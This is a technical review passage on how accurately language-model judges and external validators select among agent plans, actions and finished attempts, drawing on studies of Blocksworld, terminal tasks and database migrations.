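A judge from another family helps only if it understands tasks that the planner misunderstands. In *PROVE* (2026), a study of medical image questions, a different model separated right from wrong answers better than self-checking did (AUROC 0.82 versus 0.73). But the outside judge was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.80 even when checking its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.64 to 0.65 when checking theirs. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using a stronger judge.

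Models from different companies also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. An owner would most want a strong model as a judge, but strong models may therefore be the most likely to share a strong planner's mistakes.

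Adding more models doesn't necessarily eliminate shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of this correlation may come from events that would have surprised any forecaster.

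Disagreement with a second judge can still warn of an error. Suppose each task has one correct and one incorrect plan, and each of two judges prefers the wrong plan on 30% of tasks. If their errors are independent, they agree on the wrong plan on 9% of tasks. If the second judge is wrong on half the tasks that the first gets wrong, that figure rises to 15%. They then disagree on another 30% of tasks, and the agent can ask the owner about those. If the judges share every error, they never disagree, and the second judge adds no information.

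A judge from another model family may differ from the planner mainly in strictness. When Liu and colleagues prompted Gemini 3 Flash to be stricter, it accepted fewer true and false claims, and when they prompted it to be more lenient, it accepted more of both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same ROC curve as Gemini, so its lower rate of false acceptances reflected a stricter threshold more than a better ability to tell true claims from false ones. Greater strictness alone can stop an agent from carrying out a bad plan, but it doesn't improve the choice among plans.

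*VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of an agent built on a model with 8 billion parameters, attributes its judge's poor performance to blind spots that the judge shared with the agent. It suggests using a stronger model only for judging. The added cost may be modest, since the judge made one or two calls per subtask and the agent made seven to thirteen, but the pilot did not test this.

Even recent models can be poor judges of finished code, whoever wrote it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), models reviewed code without knowing its author and were right 53% of the time about whether it worked. An external check helped more in a separate test, where agents worked through chains of 20 programming requests. When hidden tests found an error, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work. This raised the share of completed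 chains from 51% to 59%. In the migration example, loading a single date into a test copy of the new database would expose the error, even if the planner and every judge believed that the day came first.

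## Judging a plan before it is carried out

To judge a plan before it is carried out, a model has to predict what the world will look like after each step and check that the next step is possible. A step that looks sensible on its own can be impossible because of an earlier step.

### Following a plan step by step

Much of the evidence comes from classical planning problems. Their rules are complete, so a program can decide whether a plan works. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definition. A problem has a starting state s_0, a set of goal states G, and a function γ that gives the state each action leads to and has no value where the action is impossible. A plan with actions a_1, …, a_T passes through the states

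s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t),

and it is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state s_T belongs to G.

In Blocksworld, the best-known of these problems, a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. The hand can lift a block, or put another block on it, only if nothing is already on top.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem with five blocks. Blocks 4, 1, 2 and 5 form a stack, from bottom to top, and block 3 is alone on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5 and 1 on 4. The model proposed six moves: put 5 on the table, put 2 on the table, put 3 on 2, put 5 on 3, put 2 on 5, put 1 on 4. Tracking the stacks shows that the fifth move is impossible, because block 2 is by then underneath 3 and 5. The plan still reads well because all three parts of the goal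 appear in it as moves.

| Move | Is it possible? | Stacks afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4-1-2-5 and 3 |
| Put 5 on the table | Yes, nothing is on 5 | 4-1-2, 3 and 5 |
| Put 2 on the table | Yes, nothing is on 2 | 4-1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| Put 3 on 2 | Yes, nothing is on 3 or 2 | 4-1, 2-3 and 5 |
| Put 5 on 3 | Yes, nothing is on 5 or 3 | 4-1 and 2-3-5 |
| Put 2 on 5 | No, 3 is on 2 | |

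The model wrote out a similar check and correctly rejected its plan at this point, though one of its two reasons, that block 2 was no longer on the table, was false. After two more failed plans, it produced a valid one, which ended by needlessly lifting block 1 off block 4 and putting it back.

Such slips are more likely in longer plans. If a judge works out each step correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 78% chance of getting through 12 steps without a slip, but only a 45% chance of getting through 40. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trained and tested models on Blocksworld plans of up to about 40 steps, and attributes the difficulty of such problems to the need to keep a consistent picture of the world across many dependent steps.

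A Blocksworld plan is easier to judge than a database migration plan because the prompt can include all the rules and the full starting state. A judge of migration plans may lack even an exact description of what a command does.

### GPT-4 in the validator's place

A validator is a program that does this check mechanically. The standard one is VAL. According to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), VAL takes the rules, the problem and the plan, checks each action's preconditions and the final state, and reports the first action whose preconditions fail. A validator is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan, which means its false positive rate is zero.

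Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested whether GPT-4 could judge its own plans. GPT-4 wrote a plan for each of 100 Blocksworld problems, and a separate prompt asked it whether the plan was valid. If GPT-4 answered no, it used its criticism to write a new plan, for up to 15 rounds. VAL, an automated plan validator, then checked the final plans. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with its first plan, 55 with its own criticism and 88 when VAL judged the plans instead.

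GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 41% of the plans it approved did not work. The researchers report the 38 of 45 as an 84% false positive rate, but their procedure inflates that figure because GPT-4 wrote a new plan whenever it rejected an invalid one, which left few rejected plans among the final ones. Counting only final plans would make even a judge that accepted one invalid plan in five seem to accept nearly all of them.

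*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a later paper by the same group, supports this reading. GPT-4 judged 500 Blocksworld plans and accepted 85% of the valid ones and 19% of the invalid ones. (The paper gives an overall accuracy of 72%, but its counts imply 82%.) At these acceptance rates, a plan with a 40% chance of being valid would have a 75% chance once GPT-4 accepted it.

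On other problems, GPT-4 rejected almost everything. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, it accepted 4% of the correct answers and 7% of the incorrect ones, so an answer it accepted was less likely to be correct than one it rejected. In Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives actions and properties misleading names, it accepted 3 of 103 valid plans. Such a judge does serious harm in a revision loop, because the model replaces its correct answers with new and often worse ones.

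Stechly and colleagues compared several ways of using GPT-4 on 100 problems of each type:

| Problem | First answer | Self-critique, up to 15 rounds | Most common of 15 samples | 15 samples with a sound check | 25 samples with a sound check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 42% | 68% | 72% |
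| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 4% | 9% | 14% |

The last two columns show coverage, because software repeated the same prompt until an answer passed the external check or the samples ran out. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan within 15 attempts on 68 problems, but majority voting solved only 42.

Detailed criticism did not consistently beat plain sampling. On Blocksworld, 15 rounds of feedback in which VAL named the first error solved 87% of problems, well above plain sampling. On the other three problem types, 25 plain samples with a sound check beat every version of the feedback loop, although the loops had only 15 rounds.

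### Letting models propose and validators decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, concluded from such results that language models can't plan or verify plans by themselves. They reject the usual argument that checking a plan should be easier than producing one. That argument comes from complexity theory, which counts the computing steps a problem requires. If a model mostly retrieves something similar from its training text, they argue, those counts are a poor guide to which tasks it will do well. As evidence, they cite GPT-4's results on Blocksworld problems. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 of 600 ordinary problems, but only 26 of 600 when the names were replaced with misleading ones, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

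In the proposed LLM-Modulo framework, the model suggests plans and a set of external critics tests each one, with different critics covering different requirements. Their objections go back to the model for another attempt. If the critics are sound, any plan that passes is correct according to the rules they use, but whether a correct plan ever appears depends on the model's suggestions. The model can also help write the rules and translate plans into formal notation, with people checking the result.

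Writing down the rules is the main obstacle outside textbook problems. VAL reads them in a formal language called PDDL, and nobody has written a PDDL description of a particular company's database. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, PDDL written by language models usually had correct syntax but described the problem correctly only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A validator with a wrong description can approve a plan that fails when carried out. For example, if the rules for the migration omit the disk's capacity, the validator will approve every plan with a backup, even when the disk has no room for one.

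### Self-critique that tracks the state

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, obtained much better results from self-critique with models available in October 2024. They kept the basic loop, with up to ten rounds of revision, but told the judge to check each action in a plan by looking up its preconditions, deciding whether they held, and writing out the resulting state. They used VAL only to measure the outcome, except in a comparison condition where it also replaced the model as judge.

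The table gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column shows the improvement from the model judging its own plans as a share of the improvement available with VAL.

| Problem | First plan | With self-critique | With VAL as judge | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
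| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid problems involve finding a way through rooms with keys. The 89.3% figure is the most favourable because the judge also saw eight worked examples and took a majority vote of five verdicts. Without the vote, it reached 85.5%. Most hard logistics problems remained unsolved even with VAL's feedback, so the planner limited the results more than the judge did.

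Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly on logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. The procedure therefore helps only if the model can carry it out correctly.

The instructions to the judge account for most of the gain. On 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, the researchers removed parts of the prompt one after another. About 56% of the first plans were correct with every version of the prompt.

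| Instructions to the judge | Accuracy after ten revisions |
|---|---|
| The rules, the three-part check and an order to verify every action | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only the order to verify every action | 64.0% |
| Only a request to reason through the plan | 57.5% |

The loop also made the fewest model calls with the vaguest prompt, about 3,400 compared with 6,100 with the full prompt, presumably because the judge approved plans sooner.

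This helps explain the disagreement with the earlier studies. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro prompts like those of Stechly and colleagues, with one example and the problem in ordinary language, self-critique raised accuracy from 18.5% to 19.2%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning increased the gain to 9 points, and using PDDL as well increased it to 26. The better results were therefore only partly due to the newer model. The effect of notation suggests that self-critique may help agents less, because their plans are usually in ordinary language.

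### From revising one plan to choosing among several

Bohnet and colleagues used a sequential loop rather than best-of-N selection. The model writes each plan after seeing its earlier plans and their criticisms, and it stops at the first plan it approves, without ever comparing two plans. In most of the experiments it also ran at temperature zero, where parallel samples of a plan would be nearly identical. The increase from 49.8% to 89.3% therefore combines better plans with better judging, and it doesn't predict the gain from choosing among plans sampled in parallel.

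An agent could use the same method for best-of-N selection by checking each of its N plans step by step in a fresh context, discarding those with an impossible step and choosing among the rest. The judge's remaining errors would carry over too. Most were false acceptances, which also limit best-of-N selection. Some were random, since a vote of five verdicts raised accuracy on the larger problems from about 80% to 85%.

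*GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes two to four complete plans, each based on a different strategy. Before any plan is carried out, a language model scores each one in a separate context, from 0 to 100, for likely success and for keeping to a list of constraints. The system then executes the plan with the highest score. The paper reports gains of about 12% on calendar scheduling and 31% on logic puzzles over asking a model for a plan directly. The system also drafts a general plan and revises it for each strategy, so these gains don't show how much the selection added. If the user doesn't supply the constraints, a model writes them, and the planner and judge will both miss any requirement that the list omits.

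### Results from 2026

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro's judgments of agent plans with human judgments on 720 samples. The model agreed with people 92.2% of the time when its prompt included a reference answer. Without one, agreement fell to 80.8%, which more than doubled the number of disagreements. An agent choosing among new plans has no reference answer, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

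Recent models also check their plans while writing them. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a summary of Gemini's reasoning on a problem with 50 blocks. The model rechecks its plan against the starting state before answering. Judging the plan again may then add little, as with the reasoning models that had already checked their mathematics.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models, including the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on 50 planning tasks written in ordinary language. Software checked every action against a hidden PDDL description of the task. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan. Prompts that added self-criticism or tree search did not clearly outperform a direct request, although these and the other elaborate prompts used 5 to 22 times as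 many tokens.

The models did worse when they acted one step at a time and an impossible action ended the attempt. The best agent solved 40%, and adding a critic didn't help. Acting step by step should be no harder than writing a full plan, because an agent with enough steps could write the plan first and then carry it out. The agents could also check the current state before every action, which a judge reading a written plan can't do, but they changed the state far more often than they checked it. Most failures came from an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

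Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models identified these as unsolvable in under 10% of attempts. Best-of-N selection makes this mistake easy to miss, because a judge that only ranks plans will always return one, even when every plan is impossible.

Some planners may have information about whether actions are valid that their output doesn't reveal. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined models trained on valid action sequences. The models' internal activity could distinguish valid from invalid actions even when the probabilities they gave those actions did not. Ranking plans by token probability would miss this information.

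### How accurate a judge must be for tree search

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen et al.) compared reranking, which is best-of-N selection among finished candidates, with tree search, in which the judge's scores also decide which unfinished candidates to extend. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. To control the judge's accuracy, the researchers simulated it with software that had access to the right answers. The software returned the true score s with probability τ and the reversed score 1 − s otherwise.

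Reranking improved steadily as the judge's accuracy (τ) rose. Tree search did worse than reranking at every accuracy up to 80% and began to do better at about 90%, while taking 10 to 20 times as long. One reason tree search needs a more accurate judge is that it relies on the judge at every step. If a search needs five correct choices in a row, a judge that is right 80% of the time gets all five right 33% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time does so 59% of the time. When a wrong beginning gets a high score, the search hardly explores the alternatives.

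The 90% threshold comes from one old model and two kinds of task, and reaching it doesn't guarantee that tree search will do much better than reranking. Even with a perfect judge, tree search was significantly better than reranking on only one of the three datasets.

Revision loops had a related weakness. On one set of database questions, Chen and colleagues found 37 cases in which reranking returned a correct query and repeated revision did not. In 15 of them, the loop had found a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that the judge scored higher.

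Real judges fell short of 90% on the database questions. CodeLlama-13B answered 57.5% of the easier set correctly when it chose among five of its own queries, compared with 62.3% when it took the most probable token at each step. In half of 50 sampled misjudged pairs from the harder set, it had preferred a query that could not run. The researchers therefore had software reject such queries and show the judge the first rows of each result. With these changes, selection answered 65.5% of the easier set correctly. On the harder set, the judge's accuracy at telling a correct query from a wrong one rose from chance level to 79.6%.

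### Running something instead of reading it

An external check can make selection work well, even with a current model, when the agent can safely try its candidates. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) used GPT 5.6 Sol to rewrite constraint models, which are formal descriptions of optimization problems, written for a solver program. Within a time limit, the solver can find a much better solution from one correct description of a problem than from another.

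The check runs each rewritten description through a solver on three small training examples. It feeds the solver's solution back into the original description to make sure the solution breaks no rule, then compares its quality with that of the original's result. For each of 15 problems, software kept the valid rewrite that did best on the training examples and tested it on ten new ones.

| Method | Test examples improved, of 150 |
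|---|---|
| One candidate, no check | 64 |
| Best of 5 | 101 |
| Best of 10 | 110 |
| Best of 20 | 106 |
| Oracle choosing among 20 | 128 |

Much of the increase from 64 to 101 comes from avoiding invalid candidates. On four of the 15 problems, the single candidate was invalid and the method had no alternative. On the other eleven, the single candidate improved 64 of 110 examples (58%), while best-of-5 improved 67% of all examples. This check is also imperfect. It falls short of the oracle's 128 because candidates that do well on three training examples don't always do well on new ones. An agent that could also diagnose and repair its failures improved 102.8 examples on average, about the same as best-of-5.

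One rejected candidate shows why reading a plan is a poor substitute for running it. The task was to select a fixed number of items so that the total distance between them was as large as possible. GPT 5.6 Sol had added a yes-or-no variable for each pair of items to record whether both were selected. It then deleted the rule that forced the variable to "yes" for a selected pair, on the grounds that the best possible solution would set it to "yes" anyway because every distance is positive. That is true, but under a time limit the solver returns the best solution it has found so far, which can still mark a selected pair "no" and so report a total that is too low. The check rejected the candidate on two of the three examples, whereas a judge that only read the argument could easily have accepted it.

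External checks also help judge finished attempts. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 120 attempts by agents at tasks in desktop programs and had people decide which had succeeded. Code that inspected the files and the programs' settings matched the human verdict on 113. A model judge that read the agent's actions and looked at screenshots matched it on 95. The model missed errors that barely show on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.

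The coded checks needed debugging to become this reliable. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired the code for 68 of the 76. This raised agreement with people on the 120 attempts from 85.2% to 94.1%, so before the repairs the code was only about six points ahead of the model judge. The comparison also covers only tasks that suit coded checks. The researchers left out 17 tasks because code could not check every requirement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right two boxes.

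## Selection inside working agents

An agent that can't test its plans in advance still gathers evidence as it works, because every command it runs returns output. It can choose among candidate actions before running each one, or among several complete attempts at the end.

### Actions or finished attempts

*ReGE* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to recover records from a database and its log file. In one attempt, the agent opened the database before making a backup, which destroyed the log, and it could not complete the recovery. A judge of finished attempts could discard that attempt and pick a better one. A judge of actions could have saved the log by choosing to make the backup first, but only if it foresaw that opening the database would destroy the log.

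| | Choosing each action | Choosing among finished attempts |
|---|---|---|
| When the judge decides | Before every command | Once, at the end |
| What the judge can read | The task, the history so far and N proposed commands | The task and N complete records, with results |
| Environments needed | 1 | N |
| Can the judge prevent a bad step? | Yes, if it recognizes the step as bad | No, but it can reject the attempt |

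Judges often see only part of the available record. In *ReGE*, the judge of finished attempts saw at most 120 steps per attempt, with the reasoning cut to 200 characters per step and the commands to 160. In *Mid-Harness*, the judge of actions saw the proposed commands but not the reasoning the agent had written before each one.

Choosing among actions at each step can in principle achieve much more than choosing among finished attempts, with the same number of samples. Suppose a migration takes ten steps, the agent gets each step right 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. A single attempt succeeds 11% of the time. An oracle choosing among four finished attempts succeeds 37% of the time, while an oracle choosing among four actions at every step succeeds 98% of the time. In both cases, the agent samples 40 actions.

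A judge's mistakes compound in the same way. If the judge picks a correct action 85% of the time, the migration succeeds 20% of the time. If it picks one only 75% of the time, which is slightly worse than running the first action sampled, success falls to 6%. Real agents can repair many of their mistakes, so the actual differences are smaller.

### When choosing actions helps

Call an agent that runs the first action it samples the ordinary agent, and one that uses a judge the selecting agent. Let V(s) be the ordinary agent's chance of completing the task from situation s, and let Q(s, a) be its chance if it takes action a now and then continues as usual. The advantage of an action is the difference between them:

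A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

For a task that either succeeds or fails, selection changes the chance of success by

success with selection − success without = E[Σ_t A(s_t, a_t)],

where the sum covers every step that the selecting agent takes. The formula holds because Q(s_t, a_t) is the average value of V in the next situation. When the steps are added up, everything cancels except the final result and the chance of success at the start. Bhandari and colleagues prove a version in which later rewards count for less.

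Selection therefore improves the agent if the chosen actions are on average better than its usual ones in the situations it reaches while using selection. The judge doesn't have to find the best action, or even do better than chance at every step. Bhandari and colleagues also state the condition another way: the average gain from always picking the best candidate must exceed the average loss from the judge sometimes picking a worse one.

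The situations matter because selection changes where the agent goes. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a migration. In 95% of its ordinary runs, it starts by making the service read-only, and in the other 5% it starts by writing to both databases. Both routes succeed half the time if the agent then continues as usual. The judge's later choices add 4 points on the read-only route but cost 20 points on the other. Someone who tested those choices on recordings of the ordinary agent would expect a gain of

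0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 20 = 2.8 points.

But suppose the judge also scores plans that start by writing to both databases highest, and picks one whenever it appears among the eight candidates. The selecting agent then starts this way in 34% of its runs instead of 5%, because that is how often at least one of eight candidates does. Its success rate falls by about 4 points, to 46%.

Recordings can't establish how well a judge of actions will work, because a different choice leads to a different situation, with new candidates that no recording contains. *Mid-Harness* therefore ran the agent again from the start for every judge it compared.

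One way to meet the condition is to train a critic, a model that estimates Q(s, a) from the agent's past runs. If the estimates were exact, choosing the action with the highest estimate could never make the agent worse. Zainullina and colleagues trained such a critic in 2025 for software agents, whose environments are hard to restore to an earlier state. According to *Mid-Harness*, they used it to rank actions and combined this with selection among whole trajectories. Bhandari and colleagues took up the idea but replaced the trained critic with a general-purpose language model. This avoids the training, but nothing guarantees that the model's evaluations match the agent's real chances of success.

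### A small agent judging its own actions

The most detailed test of self-evaluation on single actions is *Mid-Harness*, by researchers at NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST. Their main agent was TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. It attempted 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite three times each. At every step it sampled four or eight actions, and a judge chose one to run.

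| How the agent picks each action | Success with 4 candidates | Success with 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate in a valid format | not tested | 49.7% |
| Its own listwise judgement | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Its own pointwise judgement | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| Its own pairwise judgement | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Pairwise judgement after training on GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's listwise judgement | 64.6% | 68.0% |

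Without selection, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of runs. Selecting among eight candidates by its own listwise judgement added only three successes in 294 runs, while selecting by pairwise judgement added 14, or 4.8 percentage points. A typical attempt takes about 20 steps, so each action chosen by pairwise judgement raised the chance of success by about a quarter of a percentage point on average.

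A gain of 14 runs could be due to chance. The researchers resampled the 98 tasks to estimate the uncertainty, keeping each task's three runs together. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from self-judged pairwise selection is −0.7 to 10.2 points. For the trained judge, it is 1.4 to 12.9 points. Self-judged selection gained 2.7 points with a 4B version of the agent and 2.0 points with a 27B version, and both intervals also include zero.

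Results from other settings make a real effect more likely. With self-judged pairwise selection among eight candidates, success rose in nine of ten combinations of agent and benchmark and stayed the same in the other. The agents included Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. Most of the gains were between 1 and 6 points. The ten results are not fully independent, because several used the same tasks or the same agent.

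The large gain with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge shows that TMAX-9B often proposed better actions than the ones it would have run. GPT-5.6 Sol could pick only from TMAX-9B's proposed actions, given in the same kind of list that the agent's own listwise judge used, but it raised success by 18 points instead of one. The agent's own pairwise judgement achieved about a quarter of the 18-point gain. Some of that gain probably comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's own ability to solve the tasks, because with 20 choices per attempt, a strong judge can steer a weak agent through a solution that the agent would not have followed by itself.

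Extra judging did not reliably help. When the trained judge compared each pair five times instead of once, success fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. When agents judged their own actions, having them give only the letter of the better action, without reasoning, raised the 9B agent's success from 54.8% to 56.1% but lowered the 27B agent's from 73.1% to 71.8%. The 4B agent's success fell from 41.5% to 38.1%, slightly below its 38.8% without selection. Differences this small between separate sets of runs may be noise.

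### Teaching the judge with a stronger model

*Mid-Harness* trained its judge by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. GPT-5.6 Sol compared about 117,000 pairs of actions that TMAX-9B had proposed on 244 difficult training tasks. A copy of TMAX-9B then learned to reproduce GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, scores and verdicts. The training changed only a small set of added weights, which the software switched on for judging and off for writing actions, so the agent's proposals stayed the same. The judging was no longer pure self-evaluation, because the judge had learned from a stronger model.

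On 21 tasks outside the training set, the judge's verdicts on pairs matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 74.6% of the time, up from 59.0% before training. The two models picked the same best candidate in 57.8% of situations, up from 38.5%. This agreement was highest in the first four turns, at 68.1%, and fell to 54.1% in turns 17 to 32. Later choices depend on more of what has already happened, which may make them harder to judge.

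The researchers used a third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to review the cases in which a judge disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found 3,328 clear errors by the untrained judge and 1,810 by the trained one. Of the trained judge's errors, 67.4% concerned what a command means or whether it can run in the current environment. These counts depend on Terra's assessments of the judges' verdicts, since nobody ran the rejected commands.

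In one case, the agent had to leave a web server running on port 9090. One candidate killed any process whose command line mentioned "9090" or "main.go", then started the server. But its own command line contained both strings, so it could kill itself before starting the server. The trained judge scored this candidate 7 and the alternative 5 because it gave credit for the intended launch. GPT-5.6 Sol scored them 2 and 9. In another case, the trained judge rejected a program because it computed a letter as 'a' + s1 instead of s1 + 'a', which are equivalent in C.

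A judge trained on one agent's runs may make different errors when the agent or the tasks change. The evidence is mixed. The researchers used the same comparisons, all drawn from TMAX-9B's runs, to train judges for the 4B and 27B agents, and both agents then gained 5.1 points over no selection. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, training the 9B judge did not help. The agent succeeded 26.6% of the time with the trained judge and 27.3% with the untrained one, compared with 21.7% without selection.

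### Choosing among one's own finished attempts

*Mid-Harness* also tested selection among three finished attempts. The agent's own model judged them with the pivot tournament from LLM-as-a-Verifier.

| | 4B agent | 9B agent | 27B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 38.8% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Self-judged choice among three attempts | 34.7% | 55.1% | 73.5% |
| Self-judged choice of each action | 41.5% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
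| Both | 39.8% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| At least one of three single attempts succeeds | 57.1% | 69.4% | 82.7% |

The 9B agent recovered about a quarter of the available improvement by choosing among attempts, and the 27B agent about a fifth. The 4B agent did worse than with a single attempt, by about four of the 98 tasks. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but selection returns one attempt per task, and with 98 outcomes the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points. None of the three changes is therefore clearly different from zero.

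For the two larger agents, the methods worked well together. Choosing actions makes each attempt more likely to succeed, so the judge picks among better attempts. With the trained judge choosing the actions, the 9B agent reached 66.3%.

Ouyang and colleagues found that selection achieved a similar share of the possible improvement with web-browsing agents. On 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time with one attempt and 42.2% when it picked the attempt it judged best out of five, a gain of six tasks. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 52.4% of tasks, so selection achieved about a quarter of the improvement that perfect selection would have.

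The study focused on ReasoningBank, a memory in which the agent stores lessons from earlier tasks. With this memory, the success rate rose from 49.7% with one attempt to 55.1% with the best of five. Most of that increase came from making five attempts at each task, which gave the agent better lessons to store. Even a random pick from the five succeeded 53.0% of the time. The judge's choice added the remaining 2.1 points, or four tasks, out of the 9.1 points that selection could have added.

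Liang and colleagues tested newer models on four benchmarks: terminal tasks, database queries, phone apps and searches through a fixed collection of documents. Each model made four attempts at a task and then picked the attempt it judged most likely to be fully correct.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-luna: single attempt | Chosen from four | At least one of four correct | Claude Sonnet 5: single attempt | Chosen from four | At least one of four correct |
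|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 54.0% | 64.0% | 40.4% | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| Spider2-Lite (databases) | 59.3% | 63.7% | 75.6% | 57.8% | 61.5% | 73.3% |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 53.8% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 64.1% | 74.0% | 76.1% | 74.3% | 84.7% | 85.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 seems to do worse with selection on Terminal-Bench because the single attempts were separate runs, not drawn from the sets of four. Its single run solved six of the 47 tasks on which all four attempts in the set had failed, so no judge could have picked a correct attempt for those tasks. On the 23 mixed tasks, where some of the four attempts succeeded and others failed, the judge picked a successful one 15 times, while the single run solved 12. The judge was therefore probably somewhat better than chance, and the overall drop reflects luck in the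 single run. GPT-5.6-luna's judge picked a successful attempt on about three-quarters of its 37 mixed tasks, while the single run solved 19, or about half.

On the search questions, both judges came within about two points of an oracle, probably because the choice was easy. Many searches ran out of steps before giving an answer. At least one of Claude Sonnet 5's four attempts gave an answer on 90% of a 300-question subset, and at least one was correct on 85.9% of the whole benchmark. So when any attempt gave an answer, at least one was usually correct, and the judge mainly had to avoid attempts without an answer. A majority vote over the answers did as well as the judges, at 74.0% and 84.6%.

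Finished attempts contain useful information even when none of them is good enough to submit. In *ReGE*'s main method, the model reads all four attempts, writes a plan that combines their findings and warnings, and makes a fifth attempt with that plan. On average over the four benchmarks, this raised success from 62.4% with selection to 64.6% for GPT-5.6-luna, and from 62.3% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. It used about a fifth more tokens than selection and needed a fresh environment for the last attempt. In the database recovery task, the plan included backing up both files before opening anything, and the fifth attempt passed every test.

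A new attempt can succeed on a task that all four earlier attempts failed, which selection cannot do. The plan helped only a little on such tasks. The success rate was higher with the plan than in the single run for five of the eight model-benchmark combinations, but never by more than 10 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 14.9% of these tasks on Terminal-Bench with the plan, compared with 12.8% in its single run.

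### Larger agents with a stronger judge

Bhandari and colleagues worked with larger agents but did not test self-evaluation. A separate judge, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, chose the actions, and each judge is better at the tasks than either agent it guided. The gains therefore come from both having several candidates and getting a stronger model's advice. The agents attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times with each judge. The success rates below combine the results from both judges, and the token counts include everything the agent and the judge wrote.

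| Agent | Candidates per turn | Success | Average turns | Tokens written, relative to no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (375B) | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 34 to 37 | 5.6 to 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 40 to 41 | 5.2 to 5.7 |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2 to 8.7 |

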